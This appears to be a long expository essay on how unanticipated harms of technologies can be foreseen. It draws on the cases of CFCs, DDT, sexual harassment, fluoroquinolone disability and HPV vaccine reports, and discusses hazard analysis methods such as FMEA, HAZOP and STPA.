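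*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) defends catch-alls on the grounds that they let ordinary Bayesianism handle new ideas without an extra rule. On this view, growing awareness means drawing finer distinctions. When the ornithologist thinks of thin shells, she divides the 0.1 she reserved for the catch-all into, say, 0.06 for thin shells and 0.04 for whatever remains, and leaves the probabilities of the other explanations unchanged. Her probabilities still add up to 1, but she needs a basis for the size of the original reserve.

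Experience of similar cases may give people reason to expect harms they cannot yet describe. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue that people can learn in which situations their awareness is likely to grow, even though they cannot predict what they will become aware of. In the 1920s Australians released a moth to destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and it worked. Other species introductions went less well. Someone proposing a similar release today has good reason to expect surprises without being able to list them. Testers can also estimate how often new kinds of event will occur from how often new kinds have occurred so far.

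A general allowance for unknown harms can justify measures that work whatever the harm turns out to be, such as releasing a product gradually or keeping samples. The old egg collections that Ratcliffe used served as such samples by accident. The allowance helps less in choosing between products, because each may have unknown harms. In 1930 it would not have shown that CFCs were a worse choice than the refrigerants they replaced.

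### Stanford's argument from the record

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a historical reason to keep the reserve large. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory after ruling out the rivals they could think of, without having thought of others that the evidence of the time supported equally well, some of which later scientists accepted. He inferred that today's scientists are probably in the same position, at least when they choose fundamental theories by elimination.

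One of Stanford's main cases is Charles Darwin's 1868 theory of inheritance, in which cells throughout the body shed tiny particles that gather in the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously conceived of the alternative that parent and child resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

Hazard reviews often work by elimination too. A reviewer lists the ways a product could do harm, rules them out and concludes that the product is safe. That conclusion follows only if the list is complete. Stanford was writing about scientific theories, so applying his argument to products needs separate evidence.

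Ludwig Fahrbach objected that science has grown exponentially, so most scientific work dates from recent decades, when the best theories have been fairly stable. Early failures would then be a poor guide to the present. Michael Devitt argued that methods have improved, which would also weaken the induction from past failures. Stanford later replied that modern funding and peer review may make scientists less likely to explore radical alternatives.

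For technologies, growth has a mixed effect because more scientists now look for harm, but companies also release more new substances for them to examine. The larger weakness of the induction is its sample. CFCs and DDT are famous because they surprised people, and nobody keeps a comparable record of products that have caused no surprise. Without one, the induction supports some allowance for unconceived harms but does not establish how large it should be.

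### Searching the blank cells of a table

*Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2023) proposes a way to search for possibilities nobody has yet conceived. The method uses formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that organises data in tables, with objects in the rows, attributes in the columns and a cross wherever an object has an attribute. A formal concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, where no other object has all those attributes.

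He reverses the table so that the marks show which attributes each object *lacks*, then looks for groups in the reversed version. Some of these groups may contain what he calls a seed, which links existing objects to existing attributes they were not known to have. He proves that every seed lies within one of these groups. Here is a small table for refrigerants.

| | Toxic | Flammable | Contains chlorine |
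|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | × | × | |
| Sulphur dioxide | × | | |
| Methyl chloride | × | × | × |
| CCl₂F₂ | | | × |

Five cells are blank. Two concern whether CCl₂F₂ might be toxic or flammable. These are sensible questions, but its developers had already tested for both properties. The other three are not worth investigating, because chemists know the formula of ammonia and know that sulphur dioxide does not burn.

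The loss of ozone would appear as a new column, "removes ozone", with a cross for CCl₂F₂. No existing blank corresponds to it, so there is no seed to find. Sinclair-Desgagné acknowledges that nobody can tell from the table which objects or attributes people will discover, and that it remains to be seen whether the scheme is fruitful in practice. His result about seeds is little more than the observation that a new cross can go only in a blank. A table with 100 products and 50 attributes, a fifth of it filled in, has 4,000 blanks, and the procedure does not rank them. He suggests that scientific beliefs about which links are plausible could help.

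A larger table might include columns for "reaches the stratosphere" and "releases chlorine under far-ultraviolet light". Its blank cells would have been well worth investigating in 1930, but anyone who knew to add those columns would already have done much of Molina and Rowland's thinking.

Recombining attributes produces new categories. Three yes-or-no attributes allow 2³ = 8 kinds of object, and 2⁸ = 256 possible groups of those kinds. All 256 can be defined using the original three attributes, so none can distinguish two objects that agree on all three. Recombination can still bring to mind something nobody had thought of, such as the glider for people who knew only the cells and rules of the Game of Life.

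Steele and Stefánsson draw a similar line between new combinations of existing concepts, such as a greenhouse effect on a global scale, and wholly new concepts, such as the electron before the late nineteenth century. Ozone loss is closer to a new combination. Chemists in 1930 already had the concepts of chlorine, ozone, ultraviolet light and a catalyst, but they had no reason to combine them when considering what a refrigerant might do 20 kilometres up.

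## Recognising an effect as a harm

People can record an effect of a technology and know its cause without counting the effect as a harm. Nineteenth-century engineers who drained marshes knew that the marsh birds would disappear with the water, and they called the result reclaimed land. They lacked a concept of harm under which the loss of a marsh counts as damage. With DDT, people could see that broken eggs were bad for peregrines, but they lacked the causal concepts to connect the eggs to the insecticide.

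An analysis can also leave out the people who are worse off. Suppose an automated telephone service misrecognises the speech of 50 of its 1,000 callers, a failure rate of 5%. If 40 of those 50 belong to a group of 100 callers who share an accent, the rate is 40% in that group and about 1% among everyone else. An engineer who doesn't record accents sees only the 5%, which would be the same if the failures were spread evenly. Two situations can therefore have the same overall rate but differ in the harm, which by Padoa's method shows that the overall rate cannot define the harm. The engineer knows what a failed call is but has no category in the data for the callers most affected.

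### Before "sexual harassment" had a name

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker examines what happens when people lack a concept for their own experience. Her best-known case, taken from a memoir by the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller, is that of Carmita Wood, who worked in a physics department at Cornell University. A professor there repeatedly rubbed against her and once forced kisses on her in a lift. She developed back and neck pain, and resigned after failing to get a transfer. When she applied for unemployment benefit, the investigator asked why she had left. Ashamed and unable to explain, she said her reasons were personal, and the office turned her down.

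In 1975 Wood met a group of women at Cornell who had similar stories. They considered several names for what had happened to them, including "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", before settling on "sexual harassment".

Fricker calls Wood's difficulty a hermeneutical injustice. It arises when a society's shared concepts leave out an important part of some people's experience because those people have had too little say in forming the concepts. The professor also lacked the concept, but that did him no harm. Fricker distinguishes such injustice from bad luck, such as having an illness that medicine does not yet understand. Many victims of a new technology would be unlucky in this sense, although they may have as much trouble as Wood did explaining what is wrong.

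Wood suffered the harm before it had a name. Ordinary words could have described each incident, but she had no term that a benefits office would accept as a reason for leaving a job. Nor could anyone count such cases while they were recorded on forms as "personal reasons". Once the women had a term, they could ask about it. In a 1975 survey of 155 women in upstate New York, 70% said they had experienced sexual harassment at least once. The respondents were not a random sample, so the figure is a poor guide to how common harassment was. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did not issue guidelines treating harassment as sex discrimination until 1980, and the Supreme Court took the same view in 1986.

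The philosopher Rebecca Mason objected in 2011 that Fricker mistakes the concepts of powerful people for everyone's. Women like Wood may have understood their situation well enough and lacked only an audience that shared their understanding. Wood asked for a transfer, so she evidently knew that something was wrong.

### Harms that people had already named

Designers sometimes fail to take a harm into account even after someone has plainly described it to them. *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) describes a conversation about a city traffic system that would clear the road for ambulances. A feminist scholar points out that the system would allow mass surveillance, that hackers could disrupt the whole city at once, and that patients would still have to wait when they reached the hospital. The system's admirer answers, "There are always unintended consequences," and later adds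 that hospitals have a separate budget.

His answer makes a decision about scope look like ignorance, which is why Parvin and Pollock object to the phrase. Their scene is a composite of conversations they have had, so it cannot show how often this happens, but it does show why a designer's claim that a harm was unanticipated is not enough to establish that it was.

Surveillance can still be an outside concept for the traffic system if it appears nowhere in the design record. But the designers could learn the concept from their critics, so they can't blame its absence on the limits of human knowledge.

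### How a drug reaction becomes a dictionary term

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected reactions from doctors, patients and manufacturers, all in different words. To add them up, they use a fixed vocabulary, usually the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). It has five levels of terms and, according to *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms*, over 80,000 terms in all. Oracle's manual *Code an adverse event term* gives the example of a patient who feels "queasy". The coder chooses the preferred term "Nausea", which belongs to the broad class of gastrointestinal disorders. Analysts generally count preferred terms.

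Coders who classify adverse events have to interpret what they read. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, a systematic review, found only one study that compared coders with each other. In that study, two coders chose different preferred terms for 12% of the events, and experts judged 8% of the coding medically inaccurate. A larger dictionary of terms can match a patient's words more closely, but it also spreads reports of the same reaction over more terms, leaving fewer reports under each. This problem is known as signal dilution.

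If a drug causes a syndrome, a set of symptoms that occur together, the coder may have to file a single patient's symptoms under several classes. In *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine*, for example, headache comes under nervous system disorders, fatigue under general disorders and joint pain under musculoskeletal disorders. MedDRA's intermediate groups do not reunite these symptoms, because each group contains terms from only one class. *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* notes that analysts therefore have to pick out the relevant terms before they run a detection program. To do that, they must already suspect the syndrome. Ready-made groups that cut across classes help with familiar conditions, but the US Food and Drug Administration's groups omit vague terms and some very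 rare conditions that are difficult to categorise.

Counting symptoms separately can hide a group of patients who have several of them together. Suppose a database has 1,000 reports about one drug, and joint pain, numbness and anxiety each appear in 5% of reports about other drugs. We would expect about 50 reports of each symptom for this drug. If ten more of the 1,000 patients have all three, each total rises to 60. That is only 1.2 times the expected number, so an analyst could easily dismiss it.

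If the symptoms were independent, all three would appear together in one in 8,000 reports (0.05³). The drug has at least ten such reports in 1,000, about 80 times that rate. The real contrast would be smaller, since sick people often have several symptoms at once. But an analyst would see the excess only by counting that combination, and 1,000 terms allow more than 166 million combinations of three.

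### Finding a syndrome through disability

The FDA found a syndrome of this type among people who had taken fluoroquinolones, a class of antibiotics that about 22 million Americans received from outpatient pharmacies in 2014. In 2013, FDA reviewers studying patients with disabling nerve damage noticed that 76% also had problems elsewhere in the body. They called the combination "fluoroquinolone-associated disability". To count as a case, a patient had to have problems in at least two of six body systems that lasted 30 days or more after the last dose.

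FDA's *Fluoroquinolone Safety Labeling Changes* (2017) describes how reviewers searched for cases by outcome rather than by particular symptoms. They read all 1,122 US reports from November 1997 to May 2015 that gave the outcome as disability in patients who had taken fluoroquinolones by mouth for uncomplicated sinusitis, bronchitis or urinary infections. They excluded 540 because the problems affected fewer than two of the specified body systems, and 139 because the problems had not lasted long enough. Further exclusions, such as duplicates and patients with complicated medical histories, left 178 cases.

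Of these patients, 97% had trouble with muscles, joints or tendons, 68% had neuropsychiatric symptoms such as insomnia or anxiety, and 63% had peripheral nerve symptoms. Many said their doctors could not explain the symptoms. The FDA had received 85% of the reports directly, compared with 2% to 6% for drugs in general, and the reviewers credited the many patients who had described similar experiences. The reviewers found more accounts of the pattern in newspapers and on social media than in medical journals, though one doctor, Jay Cohen, had published on it in 2001.

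The drugs' labels already warned separately about damage to tendons, peripheral nerves and the central nervous system. In July 2016, FDA (2016) announced a new warning that these effects could occur together in the same patient and might be permanent. The agency also advised doctors to keep the drugs for patients with no other treatment for the three kinds of infection.

The 178 cases cannot show how common the syndrome is, because reporting is voluntary. They also do not prove that it is a single disease, because the reviewers' definition determined which reports counted. A comparison with other drugs gives some support for a real effect. Disability accounted for 10% to 31% of the serious reports for each of the five fluoroquinolones, but no more than 7% for each of nine other antibiotics. Press coverage may have contributed to this difference by encouraging people to report.

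### A pattern without a demonstrated harm

A computer can also look for symptoms that occur together without anyone naming a syndrome first. *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports* (Ward, Thorsen and colleagues, 2019) did this with 963 Danish reports about girls and women who had received a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). The reports contained 1,144 different terms, three quarters of which appeared in five reports or fewer. The final model used only the 192 most frequent terms, so an unusual symptom had little chance of affecting the result.

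The model sorted the reports into four clusters. Ward and colleagues concluded that media attention had probably stimulated one of them, a cluster of 130 reports whose symptoms together looked like a syndrome. Of these reports, 78% mentioned cognitive disorder, 77% abdominal pain and 60% disturbed sleep. The cluster was also concentrated in time, with 95% of its reports arriving after the start of 2015. In March of that year, a television documentary about the vaccine's supposed side effects alarmed the Danish public.

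The European Medicines Agency reviewed the three syndromes that people suspected the HPV vaccine of causing, including chronic fatigue syndrome, and concluded in November 2015 that the evidence did not support a causal link. A study that followed girls across Norway also found no increased risk of chronic fatigue syndrome. The patients may well have been ill, but a cluster of reports could not show that the vaccine was responsible. The alarm itself did harm, since by September 2016 only 41% of Danish girls born in 2003 had received the vaccine.

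### Harms that need no new concept

A defender of the sufficiency claim can argue that people will recognise the gravest harms in familiar terms, such as death, injury and the loss of a home, whatever technology causes them. The fluoroquinolone reviewers, for example, began with "disability", a word that every doctor already knew. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, report that safety engineers have traditionally concentrated on harm to human health, property and the environment. CFCs also support the argument, because nobody needed a new concept of harm to recognise skin cancer as one.

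This is a good argument about recognising harm, but it does not help anyone derive the harm before release. General terms may also fail to reveal a pattern. If a drug raises the number of heart attacks from 10 to 12 in every 1,000 patients, each heart attack still looks ordinary, so someone has to compare patients who took the drug with those who did not to see the increase. "She lost her job" clearly described what happened to Carmita Wood, but it did not connect her case with anyone else's.

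### Lists of AI harms and stretched terms

Researchers have tried to help AI developers by listing the harms to look for. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five groups: demeaning portrayals of social groups, unfair distribution of resources, worse service for some users, damage to relations between people, and damage to society as a whole. Like drug coders, they fitted varied descriptions into established terms. For example, they sorted the 14 kinds of harmful portrayal they found into an existing scheme of six.

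Shelby and colleagues stopped looking for papers when new ones no longer added themes. This is a reasonable way to survey a literature, but it cannot show that the literature covers the harms. They acknowledge that scholars may have failed to recognise many types of harm, and that their review leaves out the work of community campaigners. They also warn that a list can divert attention from harms that are not on it.

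Adding terms also has a drawback. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. People later applied it to milder acts (vertical creep) and to new settings such as offices (horizontal creep). Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has widened both vertically, to include low mood as well as severe psychological injury, and horizontally, to include systemic injustice and human extinction.

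Fearnley and Habli see benefits in the broader use of "safety", because developers have to consider more kinds of damage and specify which ones they have dealt with. But a term that covers everything no longer helps anyone set priorities. They quote John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, who complained that a 2023 international declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Their evidence for this creep is a selection of definitions and statements, and they start from safety engineering, so part of the contrast may come from two fields using the word differently. Extinction also seems an odd example of a new kind of harm, since it would kill everyone and death is a familiar harm, though Fearnley and Habli reply that discussions of extinction include the loss of human autonomy.

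A critic of the sufficiency claim could exploit concept creep by widening "harm" after a product's release until it covers something the designers missed, much as a defender could keep adding to the design concepts. One safeguard is to count a newly named harm only if people can point to damage without using the new name. Wood lost her income before anyone spoke of sexual harassment, and fluoroquinolone patients had to give up work before the FDA named their condition. This safeguard would exclude some real harms, such as a demeaning portrayal that affects nobody's income or health, so it favours the sufficiency claim.

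## How far hazard analysis based on the design can go

Engineers already have the concepts to describe many of the harms they worry about, such as death, injury and fire. They use hazard analysis to search a design systematically for ways it could cause these harms. Hazard analysis is the best practical evidence for the claim that design concepts alone are enough to identify unanticipated harms, because it can reveal hazards the designers missed, using concepts they already had.

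One cooling line is enough to show how they work. A pump takes water from a tank and sends it through a hand-operated valve into a pool of spent nuclear fuel. A flow meter controls the pump's speed. The fuel keeps giving off heat, so if the normal cooling stops, the pool eventually boils and the line has to replace the water that boils away. Suppose the fuel gives off 2,000 kilowatts and the new water arrives at 20 °C. Each kilogram takes 335 kilojoules to reach boiling point and another 2,257 to turn into steam, so the line must supply at least

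2,000/(335 + 2,257) ≈ 0.77 kilograms a second.

### Failing one part at a time

In a failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military introduced in 1949, an engineer lists the ways each part of a design can fail, called failure modes, and works out how each one affects the rest of the system. Many engineers also score each failure mode for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide which to deal with first.

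| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the line | Effect on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Does not start | No flow | Water boils away |
| Valve | Sticks closed | No flow | Water boils away |
| Flow meter | Reads too high | Pump slows down | Water level falls slowly |
| Pipe | Leaks | Some water is lost | Water level falls slowly |

The first two columns come from the parts list and from what each part is for. The engineer needs physics to fill in the others, as in Polanyi's argument about the boiler, but the designers already had to use the same physics when they chose the pump.

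The analysis normally covers failures one at a time. A system with 40 failure modes has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 sets of three. Engineers analyze combinations with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from one unwanted event, such as "no water reaches the pool", and branches down into the failures that could cause it, alone or together.

A list of parts also leaves out any part the designers forgot. The example line has no check valve, a valve that lets water through in only one direction, so an engineer going down the list to identify each part's failure modes will find no row for one.

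### Guide words

Engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for chemical plants in the 1960s. A team takes one section of the plant at a time and states what the designers intend to happen there. It then pairs each quantity, such as flow, temperature or pressure, with each of a short list of guide words. For each deviation this suggests, the team discusses its possible causes and consequences and whether the existing safeguards are adequate.

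Five of the guide words, applied to the flow in the cooling line, give these results:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No water flows | Someone left the valve closed | The pool boils down to the fuel |
| Less | Less than 0.77 kg a second | Someone opened the valve only part of the way | The level falls slowly |
| More | More than the pool needs | The flow meter reads too low | The pool overflows and the tank empties early |
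| Reverse | Water runs from the pool to the tank | The pump is off and the valve is open | The pool drains |
| Other than | Something other than clean water flows | Debris gets into the tank | Debris blocks the channels that cool the fuel |

Applying "Less" shows that the pool can lose water even while the pump is adding it, which an operator could easily miss. At 0.5 kilograms a second, heating the incoming water takes 168 kilowatts, and the other 1,832 kilowatts boil off 0.81 kilograms a second. The pool therefore has a net loss of about 27 tonnes of water a day. If its surface measures 30 square metres, the level falls by nearly a metre a day.

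By putting "reverse" in front of "flow", the team can discover that a check valve is missing. Suppose the pipe ends below the surface of the pool and the tank stands lower than the pool. If an operator stops the pump but leaves the valve open, the full pipe can act as a siphon and drain the pool down to the level of the pipe's end, even though every part is working. The team needs some elementary hydraulics to see the cause, but it can identify the deviation even if no member has heard of such an accident.

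For the amount and direction of the flow, the guide words leave nothing out. Let q be the actual flow and q₀ the intended one, with q₀ greater than zero. Every wrong value of q falls under exactly one guide word:

- No: q = 0
- Less: 0 < q < q₀
- More: q > q₀
- Reverse: q < 0

The guide word "other than" covers every deviation the other guide words leave out, but it doesn't specify any of them. The team has to think of specific possibilities, such as debris, trapped air or salt water.

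A team applying guide words to a refrigerator in 1930 would soon have reached "refrigerant flows out of the circuit". The developers had already thought of leaks. But the team would have needed chemistry that was not worked out until 1974 to trace the leaked gas's effects to the ozone layer.

### Starting from the loss

No part broke in the siphon accident, and Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks such accidents have become more important. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she writes that around 2000 she became discouraged because engineers were diligently performing safety analyses that had little apparent effect on accidents. The usual methods assume that component failures cause accidents. She thinks this was true of relatively simple electromechanical systems but is not true of systems that combine software, people and organisations.

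Her alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applied it to the real counterpart of the cooling line, a backup system at the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland. Operators there open the valves by hand and switch on the pump themselves. They can draw water from an emergency tank or from a sump, or bring in fire engines. The analysis has four steps:

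1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the losses that the people responsible will not accept, then the states of the system that can lead to them. Koivisto chose one loss, the melting of fuel in the pool. His two hazards were water boiling down to the top of the fuel and a blocked cooling channel.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. Koivisto's diagram runs from the shift supervisor through the field operator to the valves, the pump and the pool.
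3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could lead to a hazard: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when they should not, it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. At Loviisa the field operator might connect no water source, or the wrong one.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why an unsafe action might occur, and why a correct one might have no effect.

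The third step is similar to a HAZOP but examines commands instead of flows. At Loviisa, the fourth step produced some scenarios that involve a broken part, such as a valve stuck closed, and others that do not. In one of these, the operator connects the pump to the emergency tank, which is already empty, perhaps because the instructions are wrong. The pump, valves and tank all work as designed, but no water reaches the pool. In another, flooding or radiation keeps the operator from reaching the valves.

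Part of this search is mechanical. In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, John Thomas, also at MIT, gives the example of a computer that controls train doors. He describes its situation with five variables: the train's motion, its position, whether there is an emergency, whether someone is in the doorway, and how far the doors are open. Leaving aside cases in which the computer lacks information, these allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 combinations. Thomas reduces them to a table of five rows for the command to open the doors.

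| Motion | Emergency | Position | Is it hazardous to open the doors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Any | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | No |
| Stopped | No | Not at a platform | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | No |

In the second row, Thomas had to make a design decision, and chose to move passengers to other cars, stop the train and then open the doors. A program can generate such tables and look for conflicts between them. Thomas found a conflict involving a valve that shuts off steam from a nuclear plant's steam generator. If a pipe has ruptured and the other cooling systems are inadequate, leaving the valve open may spread contamination or cool the plant too fast, while closing it cuts off the only cooling that still works. Designers could easily miss this conflict if they considered each command separately.

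However, the program covers only combinations of its five variables. In the last row, a stopped train at a platform counts as safe, but many trains have doors on both sides, and opening those on the side away from the platform would let passengers step onto the track. Two trains can agree on all five variables and differ in which side the platform is on, so by Padoa's method the variables do not determine whether opening the doors is safe. This is only a teaching example, and Thomas's controller may operate the doors on one side only. If it operates the doors on both sides, checking all 48 rows would not reveal this hazard.

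### Design concepts and outside concepts in STPA

The inputs to the Loviisa analysis came from several places:

| Input | At Loviisa | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Fuel melts in the pool | The scope of the plant's existing risk assessment |
| Hazards | Low water, blocked channel | The design and the physics of cooling |
| Control structure | Who operates which valve | Plant documents, operating procedures and expert judgement |
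| Ways a command can be unsafe | Missing, wrongly given, badly timed, wrong duration | The method |
| Scenarios | Empty tank, radiation, trapped air | Knowledge of the plant and of how people work in it |

Most of these would count as design concepts under the test set out earlier, because that test includes the hazard records. A loss is not part of what a pump is for, but once an operator's hazard record lists "fuel melts", anyone who works from that record can use the term. STPA therefore supports the sufficiency claim more than failure mode analysis does, because it starts with more of the record.

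The analysis still depends on the choice of losses. Koivisto notes that analysts are free to choose them and can include injury, damage to equipment or pollution. A refrigerator company in 1930 could have listed "damage to the environment", but it would then have needed to identify a hazard that leads to that loss, which in this case was refrigerant in the stratosphere. The company would not have found this hazard from the control structure, because no part or user of a refrigerator sends commands to the stratosphere or receives feedback from it.

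Some researchers deliberately bring in concepts from outside the design. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, found that hazard analysts tend to focus on uncertainties they already know about. They reviewed more than 30 safety-related topics and compiled a checklist of possible causes under six headings: human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. An engineer who has considered only whether a machine can carry out a repair might find "fatigue" or "staffing" on the list. Leong and colleagues showed that the checklist fits into STPA, but did not measure how many more real hazards it helps analysts find. They also warned against relying on it too much, because it may not be complete.

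### Comparisons on the same system

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) claims that in every comparison between their method, STPA, and older methods, STPA found all the causes they found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all.

In 2013 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, published the comparison that comes closest to a fair test. Experts in different hazard analysis methods examined the same system, which injects cooling water into a nuclear reactor at high pressure. An accident had already happened with this design, but the analysts did not know about it. Leveson writes that only STPA found a scenario for that accident. The blinding makes this much better evidence than a demonstration on a known accident. But the test covered only one accident, and because different experts used each method, the result may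 reflect their skill as much as the method.

The study's independence is also in some doubt. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) cites it as research independent of the developers of STPA, but Thomas also lists it among the applications of his own version of the method.

Thomas and colleagues ran a trial at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in which 59 staff members took part in seminars and workshops. In the workshops, randomly assigned groups of two to eight people used STPA on two real nuclear systems. Nobody told them that each system contained flaws that professional teams had overlooked and that had led to real events. Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

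This shows that people who are new to STPA can use it to find flaws that earlier teams missed, but no group used another method on the same systems, so STPA may not be better than the alternatives. Fresh reviewers using HAZOP might have done as well. The staff doubted that they could yet judge a licence application that relied on STPA, partly because the quality of an analysis depends on who performs it.

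Koivisto, of the engineering firm Jensen Hughes, got a less favorable result for STPA at Loviisa. The plant's existing failure mode analysis covered 27 components with 40 failure modes, and a separate human reliability analysis had identified four operator errors. Using STPA, he found all 40 failure modes and scenarios similar to the four errors. His scenarios described the human errors in more detail, and experts found the control diagram useful in discussions. But he concluded that STPA seemed to offer "little benefit compared to the added analysis time".

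The Loviisa system is relatively simple and has no automatic control, so STPA's strengths were less likely to show there than on software. Koivisto also doesn't describe any blinding. If he had seen the existing list before he started, finding all 40 items again would not be surprising.

Koivisto also observes that the number of scenarios depends heavily on how far the analyst combines similar ones, which weakens the claim of "many more" causes. "The operator connects the wrong source" could count as one scenario, or as three if the analyst separates wrong instructions, the wrong procedure and a mistaken picture of the situation. A comparison of totals may therefore measure how finely each analyst divides the causes. Counting how many later accidents each method had identified in advance would be a better test, but a much slower one.

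Developers of hazard analysis methods often test them on systems with known problems. Sandia National Laboratories, a US research organisation, combined STPA with fault trees and reported that the combination always found the root cause when its staff applied it to plant systems with known issues. Knowing that a system has a problem gives analysts a reason to keep looking until they find one, and reviewers of a new design don't have that reason.

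### What people miss in a familiar description

People who have every concept they need may still not notice what is missing from a list. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with a fault tree for a car that will not start. The full tree had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of starting failures each branch would account for. Those who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems".

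A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had attributed 39.0% of failures. If the second group had noticed the omission, it should have added that share to "all other problems", for a total of 46.8%, but it assigned that category only 14.0%. A third group, whose tree lacked three other branches, assigned the category 22.7%, while the first group's estimates implied 61.1%. Experienced mechanics also made too little allowance for missing branches.

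Edward Hirt and John Castellan objected in 1988 that some people may have assigned the missing causes to the remaining branches, for example by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. That would explain part of the effect even if nobody had forgotten the ignition. Participants also made their estimates from someone else's tree, which is different from building one. Still, the experiment suggests that reading through a finished hazard list is a poor way to check whether it is complete. The effect was not caused by a missing concept, since everyone in the study knew that cars have ignition systems.

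People also overlook features of an object when they think about what it is for. In 2012, the psychologist Tony McCaffrey proposed a remedy in which a person mentally divides the object into parts and checks whether each part's description implies a use. If it does, the person describes the part again by its material, shape or size. For example, the person would call a candle's wick a string, because "wick" implies burning.

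In one of McCaffrey's problems, people had to fasten two heavy steel rings together using only a candle, a match and a steel cube. The solution is to scrape away the wax with the cube and tie the rings together with the wick. People who had learned the technique solved 67% more problems of this kind than a control group.

The same kind of redescription can reveal a hazard. Describing an AirTag as "a small radio device that reports where it is" instead of "a device for finding lost keys" makes stalking easier to think of. Redescription works less well for CFCs, because "a stable molecule of carbon, chlorine and fluorine" draws attention to the chlorine but doesn't indicate where it will go. McCaffrey tested the technique on useful solutions that the experimenter already knew, so it is still unclear how well it works for harms that nobody knows about.

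### Methods that nobody uses

These techniques help only if someone uses them. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, 18 of whom had seen their own work have unintended consequences, but none looked for such consequences proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time considering them, and four said they spent none.

Several researchers relied on the ethics boards that approve studies involving human subjects. These boards protect participants, and the US rules exclude effects on society at large from their review. Others assumed that good intentions made harm unlikely. One researcher put a prototype language system online and expected few people to try it, because such demonstrations usually attract little attention. The public then sent it more than a million inputs meant to make it go wrong.

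Tools for thinking ahead exist, such as a set of cards that prompts designers to consider what would happen if people used their system in other countries. Pang and Reinecke (2023), in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, report that none of the 20 researchers used such tools routinely, and propose giving developers a collection of past incidents, grouped by type, to prompt ideas. Do and colleagues did not sort the 18 researchers' experiences by whether a systematic search could have found the problem beforehand, so the interviews cannot show how many of the surprises came from not looking.

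### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will sooner or later have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Such systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately understand. They are also tightly coupled, so a change in one part quickly affects others. Perrow thought that people should not build such a system if an accident of this kind would be catastrophic.

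In the accidents Perrow had in mind, several failures combine, and an engineer could describe each of them in the terms of the design. But there are too many combinations to work through. Even a system with only 40 failure modes has 9,880 sets of three. His argument is therefore about the difficulty of deriving harms from the design, not about whether the design's concepts are enough to state them.

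He also argued that safety devices make matters worse, because each one adds complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a case that supports this. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's point about redundancy (adding backups and protective devices), but reply that it is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Plugs that fit only the right sockets prevent wiring errors without adding complexity.

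One recommendation is to replace hazardous materials with non-hazardous ones. General Motors did this when it replaced toxic and flammable refrigerants with CFCs. The advice is sound for known hazards, but calling a material "non-hazardous" can only mean that nobody has found a hazard in it yet.

### Lifeboats

Protection is possible even when the list of causes is incomplete. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that analysts usually cannot predict every way a complex system might have an accident, but they point out that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone knowing all the causes of sinking. A lifeboat is useful whether the ship has hit ice, caught fire or sprung a leak. Similarly, the operators at Loviisa can bring in fire engines to pump water into the pool without first finding out why the normal cooling stopped.

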